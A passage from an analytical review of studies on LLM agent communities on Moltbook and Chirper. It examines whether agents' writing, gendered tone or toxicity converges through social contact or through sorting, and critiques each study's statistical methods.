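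Huang and colleagues ran all their agents on Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, so it is unknown whether agents on another model would form the same clusters. *Human Values Matter* (2026) also used Schwartz's values, but tested how a value affects a whole community when every agent holds it. Strengthening benevolence made the simulated community more stable, and strengthening tradition made it less stable. This is evidence that prompted values can change collective behaviour, though it doesn't concern divisions between agents.

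Other experiments with several models suggest that many agents never properly adopt the values in their prompts. For *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey. The personas ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or a small Gemma model and held about 4,000 conversations on topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. More than half failed to express their assigned values from the start. The test may account for some of these failures, since a discussion of water limits need not reveal whether someone is traditional or secular.

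The agents kept summaries of their earlier conversations, so those conversations could change them, but only 2–7% drifted substantially from their values. In terms of the averaging model, the prompt often failed to put an agent at its intended starting position s, but conversation moved few agents far from where they began.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, compared many more models, using survey answers instead of conversations. They prompted 18 models to answer 223 questions from the same survey as typical members of different cultures. For two agents with answers x and y, they measured the distance as

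Div(x, y) = 100 · √(Σ (x_k − y_k)²) / √(Σ Δ_k²)

where k runs over the questions and Δ_k is the largest possible difference on question k. A group's diversity is the average distance over all its pairs.

For five agents representing Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, diversity ranged from 20.4 with Qwen2.5 to 36.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure for people, calculated from the most common answer to each question in each country, was 44.1. The same five cultural identities therefore produced different amounts of variety depending on the model, which is the kind of interaction that Wilson and colleagues could not measure. But part of the variation is noise, because random sampling alone produced distances of about 7 to 15, and the models did not all use the same sampling settings.

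Running the five agents on different models increased diversity only slightly. Xu and colleagues evaluated all 1.89 million ways to assign the 18 models to the five cultures, and the most diverse assignment beat the most diverse single-model group by 1.65 points. They also let agents on the same model see one another's previous answers before responding again. One round of this reduced diversity by 1.27 points on average, and no group regained its original diversity in later rounds. The loss was small compared with the eight-point gap that already separated the most diverse single-model group from people.

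## Contact and sorting in Moltbook's communities

In laboratory conversations, few agents moved far from the positions their prompts assigned them. Moltbook allows a much larger test, because its agents can read and answer one another for weeks. If contact changes what agents write, posts by members of the same submolt should become more similar over time.

Two studies of Moltbook seem to disagree. Li, Li and Zhou found that agents hardly responded to one another in the site's first twelve days. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 submolts, or forums, for 100 days and found that some became more uniform internally while their vocabularies moved apart. They attribute this to sorting, in which agents join forums that already suit them and those that fit stay longer. If so, distinct communities could form on Moltbook without any agent changing how it writes.

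### Twelve days of posts

Li, Li and Zhou studied Moltbook's public record from its launch to 8 February 2026. After they removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times unchanged, the record contained 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors. The average post was nearly the same from day to day, but individual posts had little in common, with a similarity of about 0.1 to 0.2, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, which reports values from the researchers' chart.

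The average of Moltbook's posts can stay stable while their subjects change a lot, because it includes whatever all the posts share. For *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) sampled the site about every six hours in April and May and averaged up to 250 posts of similar age each time. Consecutive averages had a similarity of 0.96, which fell to between 0.36 and 0.39 after she subtracted the average of the whole two months. Some of that fall is noise, because by a rough calculation from her figures, about half of the remaining variation comes from chance differences between batches of 250 posts. Even so, the site's subjects probably shift more than the 0.96 suggests.

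Li, Li and Zhou compared each post with the ten most similar posts from the same day to see whether posts were forming tighter clusters. These similarities rose for about three days and then stayed level. The early rise could have come from the growing number of posts alone, without any change in how agents wrote. Daily posts were growing to tens of thousands, and the ten closest posts out of 30,000 will usually be more similar than the ten closest out of 300. The level period that followed is better evidence against tightening, though it lasted little more than a week.

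They also followed individual agents. For each agent with at least ten posts, they averaged the embeddings of the earlier half and of the later half, and defined drift as

D = 1 − cos(early average, late average)

Drift was modest, and it was smallest among the agents that posted most. They interpret this as inertia, but the same pattern would appear if no agent ever changed. Suppose that any two posts by an agent have similarity c, whenever it wrote them, and that each half contains n posts. The expected drift is then roughly

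D ≈ (1 − c) / (1 + (n − 1) c)

With c = 0.4, an agent with ten posts would show a drift of 0.23 and an agent with 100 posts a drift of 0.03. The difference would arise only because the busier agent's averages are more precise. Li, Li and Zhou mention this small-sample problem for occasional posters but still count the pattern as a sign of stability.

The drifts had no common direction, but noise weakens this result too, because random variation between two sets of five posts would hide a small shift that all agents shared. A comparison with the average of all posts on the site is more convincing. Agents were as likely to move away from that average as toward it, and noise should not hide a general movement toward it, since noise affects both halves of an agent's record equally. However, this measure would miss an agent that became more like the other members of its own forum without moving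 closer to the site average.

### Testing for a response to votes and comments

Votes could teach agents what to write. To test this, Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into successive windows of, for example, ten. In each window they picked the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and asked whether the agent's next ten posts were more like the successful ones. They call their measure Net Progress. With d for cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity,

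NP = [d(next, low) − d(current, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(current, high)]

Here "next" and "current" are the average embeddings of the two windows, and "high" and "low" are the averages of the best and worst posts in the current one. Suppose the current average is 0.20 from both the high and the low posts, and the next average is 0.35 from the high posts and 0.41 from the low ones. Net Progress is then

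(0.41 − 0.20) − (0.35 − 0.20) = 0.06

Both distances grew, mainly because the current average includes the posts it is compared with and the next average does not. The subtraction cancels most of that effect. The remainder is positive, so this agent's writing moved in the direction of its successful posts.

One agent could score 0.06 on Net Progress by luck, so the study also shuffled the vote scores among the posts in each window and recalculated Net Progress. Shuffling breaks the link between posts and votes but leaves the agent's writing unchanged. The real values centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones, both for embeddings and for short word sequences.

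A second test concerned the posts that agents comment on. Li, Li and Zhou took, for example, the 20 posts that an agent wrote before a comment and the 20 it wrote after, and compared both sets with the post it had commented on:

Δ = (mean similarity of the 20 later posts to the target) − (mean similarity of the 20 earlier posts to the target)

The whole site may take up a subject on the same day, which would raise Δ without any influence from the target. The baseline therefore repeats the calculation with random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. If similarity to the target rose from 0.15 to 0.17, and similarity to the random post rose from 0.13 to 0.15, the comment would have made no difference. In the data, Δ centred on zero and largely matched the baseline.

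These tests are well suited to finding lasting changes in busy agents, but they measure little of other kinds of influence. With windows of that size, an agent needs 20 posts to enter the vote test and 40 to enter the comment test, while the average author in the data wrote 7.5. The comment test also counts every comment separately, and ten accounts wrote 42% of all comments. The most active left 166,624, or about one every six seconds for twelve days. If such accounts also posted often enough to qualify, they would dominate the result, even though a program that comments at this rate is unlikely to be changed by what it comments on.

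The comment test would also miss a brief effect. If commenting made the agent's next post more similar to the target by 0.2 and left the other 19 posts unchanged, Δ would be only 0.01. There are signs of such immediate responses. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a GPT model to label open hostility in posts and comments from the first month. The share of hostile comments was 13.7% under hostile posts and 3.6% under others. A divisive subject could provoke both the post and the comments, but agents may also be reacting to the text they read.

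Feng and colleagues also report a lasting response to votes. They measured how similar 9,214 agents' posts were to the agents' persona descriptions before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Similarity fell for 71% of the agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as drift caused by social reward.

Other causes are at least as likely. An agent's early posts often introduce it, and an introduction resembles a persona description. In Feng and colleagues' own data, agents active for at least a week moved away from their personas over those seven days, whatever votes they received. The whole site's subject matter also changed abruptly. On 9 February, the day after Li, Li and Zhou's data end, 96% of all posts were machine-readable messages belonging to mbc-20, a token trading system within Moltbook. An agent that joined in would appear to have abandoned its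 persona. To isolate the effect of the votes, Feng and colleagues would have to repeat the comparison around a randomly chosen post by each agent, a baseline they do not report.

### Explaining the inertia

Li, Li and Zhou attribute this inertia to the agents' underlying model or initial prompt, but they observed neither. They found only that two kinds of contact had no measurable lasting effect, which could have other explanations. An owner may give the agent the same task each day, or the agent's software may keep showing it the same kind of post. Agents may also be able to change but rarely encounter anything that would change them.

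Some evidence supports this last possibility. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts from 27 January to 9 March and used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes to them. New hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents may post, changed behaviour immediately. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had little visible effect until Moltbook added it to the checklist that agents carry out at each visit. This evidence is based on timing rather than an experiment, but it suggests that agents readily change their behaviour when their instructions change.

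Other agents' words play a much smaller part in that process. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, so most replies probably had little chance to influence the author. Votes also carry little information, since 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. In the averaging model, the weight λ on other agents' positions would be close to zero for most agents on Moltbook, whichever underlying model they run on. The same agents might influence one another far more on a site whose checklist included reading every reply and keeping notes.

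### Forums that grew more uniform

Li, Han and colleagues studied a longer period, using an archive of 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments by about 179,000 agents from 27 January to 6 May 2026. They chose 42 submolts that had at least 50 agents and 500 posts and met minimum levels of weekly activity and comments. They excluded the catch-all submolt "general", where most agents had been active, because it has no specific subject. The 42 submolts contain 377,018 posts, or 12% of all posts in the archive.

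Researchers calculated the average embedding similarity over all pairs of posts in each forum each week, then fitted a straight line to each forum's weekly values. A rising line means the posts are becoming more alike. After a correction for testing many forums, similarity rose significantly in 12 forums and fell significantly in 8. The average slope was +0.004 per week. For random posts drawn from all 42 forums together, the slope was −0.003, so the forums as a whole were becoming more varied.

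These averages give a small forum the same weight as a large one. The 12 forums that were becoming more uniform contain only about 5% of the posts in the study, and the 8 that were becoming more varied contain about 25%. The converging forums are mostly small and specialised, such as those for coding and gaming, while the diverging ones include the large forums for introductions, security and AI.

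The strongest convergence was in a forum about the digital currency USDC, with a slope of 0.045 per week. Over 17 active weeks, the fitted similarity would rise by about 0.7. Posts can hardly become that much more alike unless many end up as near-copies, which looks more like automated posting than a community style. Without this forum, the average slope falls from 0.0037 to 0.0026. (The timing is also a little uncertain. The paper describes 18 weeks numbered 5 to 22, but its dates cover only 15 calendar weeks and end in week 19.)

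A forum can also become more uniform because fewer agents are posting in it. If 100 agents post equally often, two random posts come from the same agent 1% of the time. If only five remain, this happens 20% of the time. Suppose that posts by the same agent have a similarity of 0.45, and posts by different agents 0.20. The average similarity would rise from 0.2025 to 0.25, even though no agent changed and the remaining ones were no more alike than before. Over 14 weeks, that is a rise of 0.0034 per week, close to the average slope in the study. Leaving out pairs of posts by the same agent would remove this effect, but Li, Han and colleagues do not report doing so.

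They did test several other explanations. When they shuffled the dates of the posts within each forum 1,000 times, 22 of the 23 rising slopes exceeded every shuffled slope. This ties the rises to the dates of the posts but doesn't identify their cause. When they subtracted the site's average embedding for each week, 32 of the 42 forums had rising slopes, 21 of them significant, so a sitewide change is an unlikely cause. The subtraction would not remove the effect of a new model version that reached mainly the agents in one forum.

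A forum might also become more uniform because its agents discuss fewer subjects. Li, Han and colleagues sorted each forum's posts into five topics and measured convergence within each topic. Of 170 combinations of forum and topic, 103 had rising slopes, but only 27 were significant. Some convergence remains within topics, but agents could still be narrowing their subjects within each topic, since five topics per forum are broad.

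### Vocabularies that moved apart

For differences between forums, Li, Han and colleagues counted how often each forum used the 10,000 most common words, excluding words such as "the". They compared two forums' word shares, P and Q, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is the entropy of a word distribution, a measure of how evenly the text is spread over many words. If each word is equally common in both forums, the mixture is no more varied than either forum and the divergence is zero. The fewer words they share, the more varied the mixture and the higher the divergence. The average divergence over all 861 pairs of forums rose from 0.39 in the first week to 0.52 in the last. Divergence trended upward for 816 pairs, significantly for 443 of them.

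However, divergence also rises when there is less text to compare. Two short samples will contain different rare words even if their authors have exactly the same vocabulary. For two samples of N words each from a shared vocabulary of K words, the expected divergence is roughly

(K − 1) / (4N)

when the entropies use natural logarithms and N is well above K. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, samples of 5,000 words would show a divergence of 0.05, and samples of 2,500 words a divergence of 0.10. Kopteva found how sensitive such measures can be on Moltbook. In May, the entropy of her samples had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of posts in them, partly because of a few very small samples.

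Sample size could have a large effect on this result. The smallest forums in the study had fewer than 40 posts a week, far too few to represent a list of 10,000 words. Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that, during the study period, a redesign of the heartbeat instructions halved the number of daily posts across the site after 1 March. If the 42 forums shrank too, some of the rise from 0.39 to 0.52 would be an effect of sample size. Li, Han and colleagues could have settled this by drawing the same number of words from each forum and week, but they do not report doing so.

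Some of the change in vocabulary is real. In the submolt agentinfrastructure, for example, general technical terms gave way to words about regulation and governance. But this is a change of subject as much as of style. Agents that write about regulation will use its vocabulary even if nothing else about their writing changes.

### Did agents adapt, or did forums sort them?

Li, Han and colleagues then asked whether forums became more uniform because their members changed. They repeated the analysis with only the agents active in at least 10 weeks, which was possible in 31 of the 42 forums. Most slopes were negative or near zero, and none of the forums that had converged as a whole showed a significant rise among these long-standing members. If agents gradually adopted their forum's style, these members should have converged most, because they had the most time to do so.

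The result makes gradual convergence among regular members unlikely as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Several of the converging forums had only about 100 to 300 agents, so the number active for ten weeks must have been small, and a modest rise in similarity could easily fail to reach significance. Regulars could also have adapted to their community without becoming more similar to one another, for example if they all moved from technical subjects to regulation together.

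The main evidence for sorting comes from newcomers. Li, Han and colleagues compared an agent's first post in a forum with the average of that forum's posts at the time, and with the average of another forum chosen at random. Across 21,849 cases, the similarity was 0.47 with the agent's own forum and 0.34 with the other. First posts were closer to the agent's own forum in 41 of the 42 forums, and the gap was largest for USDC (0.40) and cybersecurity (0.34). The researchers conclude that newcomers choose forums whose language already matches their own.

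A first post in a cybersecurity forum will resemble other posts there if it is about cybersecurity, whether the agent's persona drew it to the forum or the agent chose the forum at random. The agent may also have read the forum before posting, so its first post may already be a response to the community and does not show what the agent was like before contact.

Li, Han and colleagues considered a related objection, that agents' public descriptions simply announce what they will write about. Descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' fit, and first posts were closer to the forum's average than the descriptions were. But posts would resemble other posts more than they resemble short profiles in any case. Newcomers with an uninformative description, such as one that says only that the agent is autonomous, still fitted their forum better than a random one by 0.10. This finding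 suits the explanation that agents write to the topic at least as well as it suits sorting, because these agents had no stated interest to guide their choice. (They may have had detailed persona prompts, which the archive does not contain.)

Evidence from outside the study doesn't clearly support the idea that agents seek out forums that suit them. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile, and that 92.5% of communities covered every topic in roughly equal proportions. The second figure covers thousands of submolts, most of them probably small or inactive, so it doesn't contradict the finding that some of the 42 busier ones had a distinct character. A fairer test of sorting would check whether the posts an agent wrote before first visiting a forum predict which forum it joins.

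Sorting also requires agents that fit poorly to leave sooner. Li, Han and colleagues divided 12,140 agents with at least three posts into a half closer to their forum's average and a half further from it. The closer half remained active for 3.69 weeks on average and the other half for 3.40, a difference of two days. The better-fitting agents also posted more, at 8.1 posts a week against 6.8. But agents that post often contribute more to the forum's average. The researchers compared each post with an average that excluded the post itself but included the same agent's other posts, so busy agents would look more typical even if they wrote about something unusual. It is also unclear why a poor fit would make an agent leave. An account usually stops posting when its owner turns the program off, and the archive doesn't record why.

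Agents that fit a forum might be more likely to stay if their posts earn more votes and owners keep popular agents running. In a regression on 348,212 posts, those more similar to their forum's average scored higher, with a coefficient of 0.28 on the logarithm of 1 plus the score. An increase of 0.1 in similarity would therefore raise 1 plus the score by about 3%, which is very little when the median post on the site scores zero. Li, Han and colleagues call similarity the strongest correlate of the score, but they compared coefficients for variables measured in different units. In a placebo test, they shuffled the scores within each forum 100 times, and the coefficient fell to almost zero. The association is therefore not a product of chance, but it could arise because popular accounts happen to stay on topic.

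The forum data don't fit well with the idea that newcomers drove convergence. Forums where more of the agents arrived late converged less, and the share of late arrivals accounted for 36% of the differences in slope. In the USDC forum, which converged most, only 2% of the agents first posted in the second half of the period, so newcomers can have done little to make it more uniform in that half. Departures, repeated posts by the remaining accounts, or both are more plausible causes.

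### The question of memory

Li, Han and colleagues assume that agents on Moltbook have no explicit memory of their past and write each post from a fixed prompt and the current thread. Zerhoudi and colleagues make a similar assumption. These assumptions conflict with how OpenClaw works. The default SOUL.md file that Dube and colleagues inspected describes the agent's files as its memory, and Wilson and colleagues had to wipe such files to run agents without memory. Li, Li and Zhou also list Moltbook's agents as having memory.

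The assumption affects what the results mean. If agents had no memory, lasting adaptation would be nearly impossible, so its absence among long-standing members would not be evidence of how agents respond to a community. If they do have memory files, adaptation was possible and apparently did not make the members more alike. Many agents probably fall between these cases, with files that record tasks and passwords but little about how other forum members write.

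An agent without memory can still adapt within a single visit by reading the forum and matching its subject and tone. Because it does this on every visit, its posts would fit the forum from the start and show no trend over time. Li, Han and colleagues found this pattern when they compared newcomers with long-standing members. They interpret it as sorting without adaptation, but immediate adaptation would produce it too. To distinguish the two, a researcher could send agents with the same model, persona and memory to randomly chosen forums. If their first posts fitted wherever they were sent, the agents would be adapting to the forum rather than choosing it.

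### Reconciling the two studies

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies covered different periods and compared different things. Li, Han and colleagues found a decline in similarity of 0.003 per week across forums. At that rate, similarity would fall by only about 0.005 over twelve days, which is too little for Li, Li and Zhou to have seen on their charts. The site may therefore have already been diversifying slowly when it looked stable in early February.

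The earlier study also covered the whole site and single agents, and both can stay the same when a forum changes. If ten agents write in a forum and the four most unusual ones stop, the forum becomes more uniform even if the other six write as before. A forum with 40 posts a week would also barely affect an average over tens of thousands of daily posts. The two studies largely agree about individual agents. Li, Li and Zhou found no movement toward the common average, and Li, Han and colleagues found little convergence among agents that stayed. Both studies were observational, however, and neither could separate selection from influence.

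### Distinct vocabularies and factions

A distinct vocabulary is enough to make a forum a cluster, but not a faction. Agents discussing cybersecurity will use different words from agents discussing music, even if the two groups get along and half their members belong to both forums. Shared authors can make forums less distinct, but a lack of shared authors isn't evidence of hostility. Feng and colleagues found that 85.6% of agents used only one submolt, but this may not indicate loyalty, because many accounts posted only a few times.

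Neither study tested whether members treat insiders and outsiders differently. The link between votes and similarity concerns the text of a post, so a visitor who writes on topic might do as well as a regular member. A vocabulary could become a sign of membership if agents began to favour posts that use it even on unrelated subjects, or to reject authors who lack it. They would have to recognise one another and remember who belongs for that to happen.

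Moltbook's agents show little sign of recognizing established members or leaders. Li, Li and Zhou posted 45 requests in five submolts, posing as a newcomer looking for accounts to follow, posts to read or general advice about the community. Thirty got no comments, and only one drew recommendations of real accounts or posts. The most influential accounts in the network of comments also changed from day to day. Established factions would normally have members or leaders that others can name, although a test with so few replies might miss a small group.

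Agents came closest to defending against outsiders when the token messages flooded forums devoted to other subjects. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in such forums that discussed the messages, of which 305 complained about them. They describe the complaints as agents enforcing their communities' norms, but the agents were objecting to a kind of message that had filled their feeds, and they also complained in many forums where the messages had not appeared. The study does not compare how agents reacted to the same message from a regular member and from a stranger.

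One of the 42 submolts is devoted to Crustafarianism, the lobster religion. Its 153 agents wrote 7,211 posts, about 47 each, the most per agent of any forum in the study. If a shared identity made agents write more alike, the effect should be visible there, but similarity rose by only 0.0029 per week, which was not statistically significant. The forum's members may have written alike from the beginning, or a few prolific accounts may have repeated themselves at a constant rate.

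## Selection and influence among Chirper's agents

On Moltbook, votes and comments had no measurable lasting effect on what agents wrote. Influence is more likely to show up on Chirper, where the software keeps brief notes on how each agent's encounters went and the records show when each agent began to follow another. Three studies there report that agents grew more like the accounts they followed, or took on the tone of the posts they answered. However, Chirper changed its underlying models during the same period, which could have produced some of these patterns without any influence.

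### A weekly score for gendered language

Fadaei and colleagues studied how masculine or feminine agents sounded, and whether agents followed others who sounded similar. From the 74,889 agents in their data, they kept the 20,080 that wrote mainly in English and had at least 100 posts. They combined each agent's original posts from a week into one document and had GPT-4o mini rate the document's language from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). To check this method, they had the model rate 1,000 Twitter accounts whose owners' gender was known, and it classified 84% correctly.

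The score depends on subject as well as style. One agent got a 20 for a week of posts about extreme sports and a business meeting. GPT-4o mini's explanations of other low scores mentioned adventure and archaeology. Two agents may therefore have similar scores only because they have similar hobbies, which on Chirper usually come from an agent's persona prompt.

Many weekly scores also come from a different week than the one they represent. The 20,080 agents produced 287,849 weekly documents, or about 14 each over 52 weeks. When an agent in the network had not posted in a given week, the researchers used its most recent earlier score or, if it had none, its next one.

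### Whom agents followed

To measure homophily, Fadaei and colleagues calculated an assortativity coefficient for each week, which is the correlation between the follower's score and the followed account's score across all follow ties. A value of 1 means the two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The coefficient was positive in all 52 weeks. It stayed close to zero in random networks that kept each agent's number of followers and number of followed accounts.

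This shows that connected agents sounded alike, but they could have become alike after connecting. The researchers therefore modelled new ties separately. For each pair of agents without a tie, the model estimates the odds that i will start to follow j in the next week:

log odds = a + b · (1 if j already follows i, otherwise 0) + c · |X_i − X_j|

In weeks 1–8, each standard deviation of difference in gender score (X) reduced the odds of a new tie by 17.5% (exp(c) = 0.825). For agents two standard deviations apart, the odds were 68% (0.825²) of those for agents with equal scores. There was no clear effect in weeks 9–16. In weeks 17–32, agents weakly preferred accounts that sounded different, and toward the end of the year they again favoured similar ones.

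Assortativity could stay positive throughout because the data contain no unfollow events, so ties from the first weeks still count in April even if the agents have since dropped them.

If Chirper still ran on ChatGPT for most of the first eight weeks, agents were sorting themselves by language while nearly all of them used models from one family. Differences between model families therefore could not explain this early preference, and the differences in language most likely came from persona prompts.

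Whether the agents preferred similar accounts is less certain. The model treats every unconnected account as available, although Chirper's software offers only a few at a time. If the software tended to offer similar accounts, the agents would appear to prefer them. The researchers also had little earlier data to fill in missing scores from the first weeks, so they must have used later scores more often. If an agent followed an account in week 2, adopted its tone and first posted in week 4, the data would show two agents that were already alike when they connected.

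### Did agents move toward the accounts they followed?

To measure influence, Fadaei and colleagues used a regression that explains how much an agent's score changes from one week to the next:

change in X_i = φ · (i's score last week) + γ · (last week's average score of the accounts i follows) + α_i + τ_t + error

A positive γ means agents moved toward the accounts they followed. φ measures an agent's tendency to return to its own usual level. The last terms are the agent fixed effect α_i, the week effect τ_t and an error.

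They estimated γ in two ways. The second uses an instrumental variable, the average score of accounts that i does not follow but that are followed by accounts i does follow. If these accounts can influence i only through the accounts i follows, this method removes the bias that arises when an agent and the accounts it follows influence each other at the same time.

| Weeks | γ, ordinary regression | γ, instrumental variable |
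|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| 9–16 | −0.02 | −0.79 (not significant) |
| 17–24 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| 25–32 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 33–40 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 41–48 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 49–52 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) |

Both methods give positive and significant results only in weeks 33–48. Fadaei and colleagues conclude that agents first chose similar accounts and later adjusted to them, as some studies have found among people.

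The effect is small in the ordinary regression. All variables are in standard deviations. Suppose the average score of the accounts an agent follows rose by one standard deviation and stayed there. The agent's own score would change until φ times its total shift cancelled γ. In weeks 41–48, φ was −0.82, so the score would settle 0.05/0.82, or about 0.06 standard deviations, higher. With the instrumental estimates, it would settle about 0.30 higher. A rise of 0.06 would hardly be noticeable, but a rise of 0.30 would matter over several months.

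The ordinary estimate for weeks 33–40 is also no larger in magnitude than the one for weeks 9–16, which is also significant but has the opposite sign. Few people would conclude from the earlier estimate that agents were deliberately sounding less like the accounts they followed, so something other than influence can evidently produce coefficients of this size.

The gap between the two methods is hard to interpret. Noise in the weekly scores would shrink the ordinary estimate, and the instrument can correct for that. But if the same hidden cause affects an agent and the more distant accounts, the instrument fails and its estimate could be too high. Agents can also search for posts and fetch trending ones, so they may read accounts they don't follow.

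### Similarity inside follow communities

Hashemi and Macy measured how similar agents' writing was by averaging the embeddings of all of each agent's posts. They used an algorithm to divide the follow network into communities, then compared each agent with members of its own community and with 100 random agents outside it. Average similarity was 1.22 times as high within communities as between them.

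Hashemi and Macy then tested whether agents were already similar before one followed the other. For each month, they divided an agent's average similarity to the accounts it followed by its average similarity to those it did not. The ratio was above 1 in every month and averaged 1.91. They interpret this to mean that agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts, but the ratio compares similarities, not probabilities.

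The test also does not establish whether the similarity or the tie came first. The network in the formula changes from month to month, but the embeddings have no date. An agent's embedding is defined as the average of its posts, which would include posts from after the tie. If two agents connected in June and only then began to write about cats, their averages for the whole year would be similar, and the test would count them as already similar in June. The tie model of Fadaei and colleagues is better evidence of selection because it mostly uses scores from the week before the tie or earlier.

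As evidence of influence, Hashemi and Macy report that connected agents became about six times as similar over a year. Similarity also rose among agents without a persona prompt, so creators' descriptions cannot be the only cause. But they show no comparison with pairs that never connected, and all agents may have been growing more alike.

Part of the rise could also come from averaging more posts. Suppose that posts by the same agent have a similarity of 0.45, about the average that Li, Yang and Zhao found on Chirper, that posts by two different agents have a similarity of 0.10, and that neither agent ever changes. The expected similarity between their average embeddings, with n posts each, is roughly

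0.10 / [(1 + (n − 1) · 0.45) / n]

This gives a similarity of 0.10 when each agent has one post and 0.22 when each has 100. If the researchers averaged all of an agent's posts up to each date, similarity would more than double as agents went from one post to 100, even if they had no influence on each other.

Two other findings suggest a site-wide change. Agents' posts became less similar to their persona prompts over time, and a commercial detector recognised their text as AI-generated more easily. Hashemi and Macy, who call their work descriptive rather than causal, suggest that agents reinforced one another's style. The agents could equally have reverted to their underlying model's default style as the persona prompt's influence weakened, or the newer models may have been easier to detect.

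A classifier trained to predict whether an agent's posts were favourable or hostile toward humans scored 80.1 out of 100 when it used only the persona prompt and 83.3 when it also used the posts and opinions of connected agents. For political leaning, the score rose from 64.2 to 69.2. Data about connected agents therefore improved the predictions somewhat, but it would have done so even if agents had only chosen like-minded accounts and never influenced one another.

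### Few signs of political camps

Hashemi and Macy identified 1,678 agents as clearly liberal and 310 as clearly conservative. If ties between these agents were random, about 26% would link a liberal to a conservative. The observed number of such ties was 0.34 times the expected number, so they made up about 9% of the total.

The assortativity coefficient was only 0.13, compared with 0.58 in a human network, so the separation was weaker than it looks. For two groups, a coefficient of 0.13 means that ties between them are 13% rarer than expected from the number of ties each group has. The expected share of such ties must then be about 0.09/0.87, or 10%, instead of 26%. So most of the shortage arose because conservative agents had few ties of any kind, and only a small part because the two sides avoided each other.

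Hashemi and Macy also report a polarisation score of 0.78, well above the 0.33–0.42 for people. Because they included only agents with a clear leaning, the score is weak evidence of how divided the whole population was.

### Toxic replies to toxic posts

Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, looked for a more direct reaction. They collected 10.4 million posts and comments from about 75,000 Chirper agents and used an automatic classifier to score the English ones for toxic language. They counted the highest-scoring 10% as toxic. They treated each post an agent commented on as a stimulus and the comment as the response.

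They chose this narrow definition of exposure because they could not observe what an agent had read. Exposure inferred from the accounts an agent followed had no meaningful correlation with the posts the agent liked or commented on. This weakens the case for influence through follow ties. If following an account barely affects what an agent reads, that account is unlikely to gradually change the agent's language, and a shared cause becomes a more likely explanation.

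Coppolillo and colleagues report that the probability of a toxic response rises with the number of posts an agent has answered and reaches 1 after about 150. But the curve is cumulative, so it would rise even if the risk per comment stayed constant. If every comment had a 3% chance of being toxic, regardless of what came before, 26% of agents would have written at least one toxic comment after 10 comments, 78% after 50 and 99% after 150.

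How often agents comment probably explains much of another result too. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered predicted with 87% accuracy whether it had ever written a toxic comment. Always guessing yes would have been right 61% of the time. Agents that comment a lot will have answered more toxic posts and had more chances to write a toxic comment. The number of toxic responses an agent wrote correlated almost as strongly with the number of non-toxic posts it had answered (0.745) as with the number of toxic ones (0.749).

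Comparing toxic and non-toxic posts directly gives better evidence. Agents that had answered toxic posts were more likely to have responded toxically than agents that had answered the same number of non-toxic posts. An agent may be matching the tone of the post it answers. It may also have chosen that post because its persona or model makes it prone to hostile exchanges.

Coppolillo and colleagues then divided agents into reactive and spontaneous types. The reactive rate is the share of toxic posts that received a toxic response from the agent, and the spontaneous rate is the share of the agent's toxic responses that went to non-toxic posts. The two rates have a correlation of −0.81, partly because of how they are defined. For example, an agent might answer ten toxic posts and also write two toxic comments under non-toxic ones. If one of its ten answers is toxic, its reactive rate is 10%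 and its spontaneous rate is 67%. If four are toxic, the rates are 40% and 33%. Each toxic answer to a toxic post raises the reactive rate, and it also lowers the spontaneous rate by adding to the agent's total toxic responses.

Gemini 2.0 Flash read the persona prompts of agents with toxic responses and found no explicit request for toxic content in about 68% of them. Coppolillo and colleagues take this as support for the role of exposure, but the toxicity could also come from the underlying model. When Chirper still ran on ChatGPT, Li, Yang and Zhao classified more than 97% of its content as non-toxic and traced much of the rest to a small number of accounts. Over the full year, Hashemi and Macy found that 31% of agents had posted something toxic at least once and that most toxic posts came from moderately toxic accounts. Agents had more time over a year to produce a toxic post, but the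 platform had also moved to open models, including some, such as Dolphin, whose developers had deliberately removed refusals from the training data.

### Does the tone last?

An agent can write a toxic comment under a toxic post without having changed in any lasting way, because the post is part of the text that the model receives. To find a lasting effect, researchers would have to check whether the agent's next posts, or its comments on harmless posts, are more toxic than before. Coppolillo and colleagues leave this for future work, including whether agents recover after a period of harmless exchanges.

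Chirper's notes on past encounters could preserve a hostile exchange, so that an agent stayed cool toward someone it had quarrelled with while its language toward everyone else remained the same. This would matter for factions, but none of the three studies tested for it, and an average score for gender or toxicity would probably not show it.

Experiments can control who provokes whom. FBK Magazine describes one in which agents played a prison guard and a prisoner. Giving the guard an abusive personality raised the conversation's toxicity by 25%, while a respectful one lowered it by 12%. The researchers also tested whether one agent's earlier toxicity helped predict the other's and found that it did not. The assigned personality mattered more than the exchange, at least in this role-play. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses a design closer to a social network.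 It makes the first agent to answer a post either toxic or neutral, keeps everything else the same, and compares the toxicity of the other agents' later messages. The comparison excludes the first agent's own messages, so any difference must come from its effect on the others.

### What a change of model could imitate

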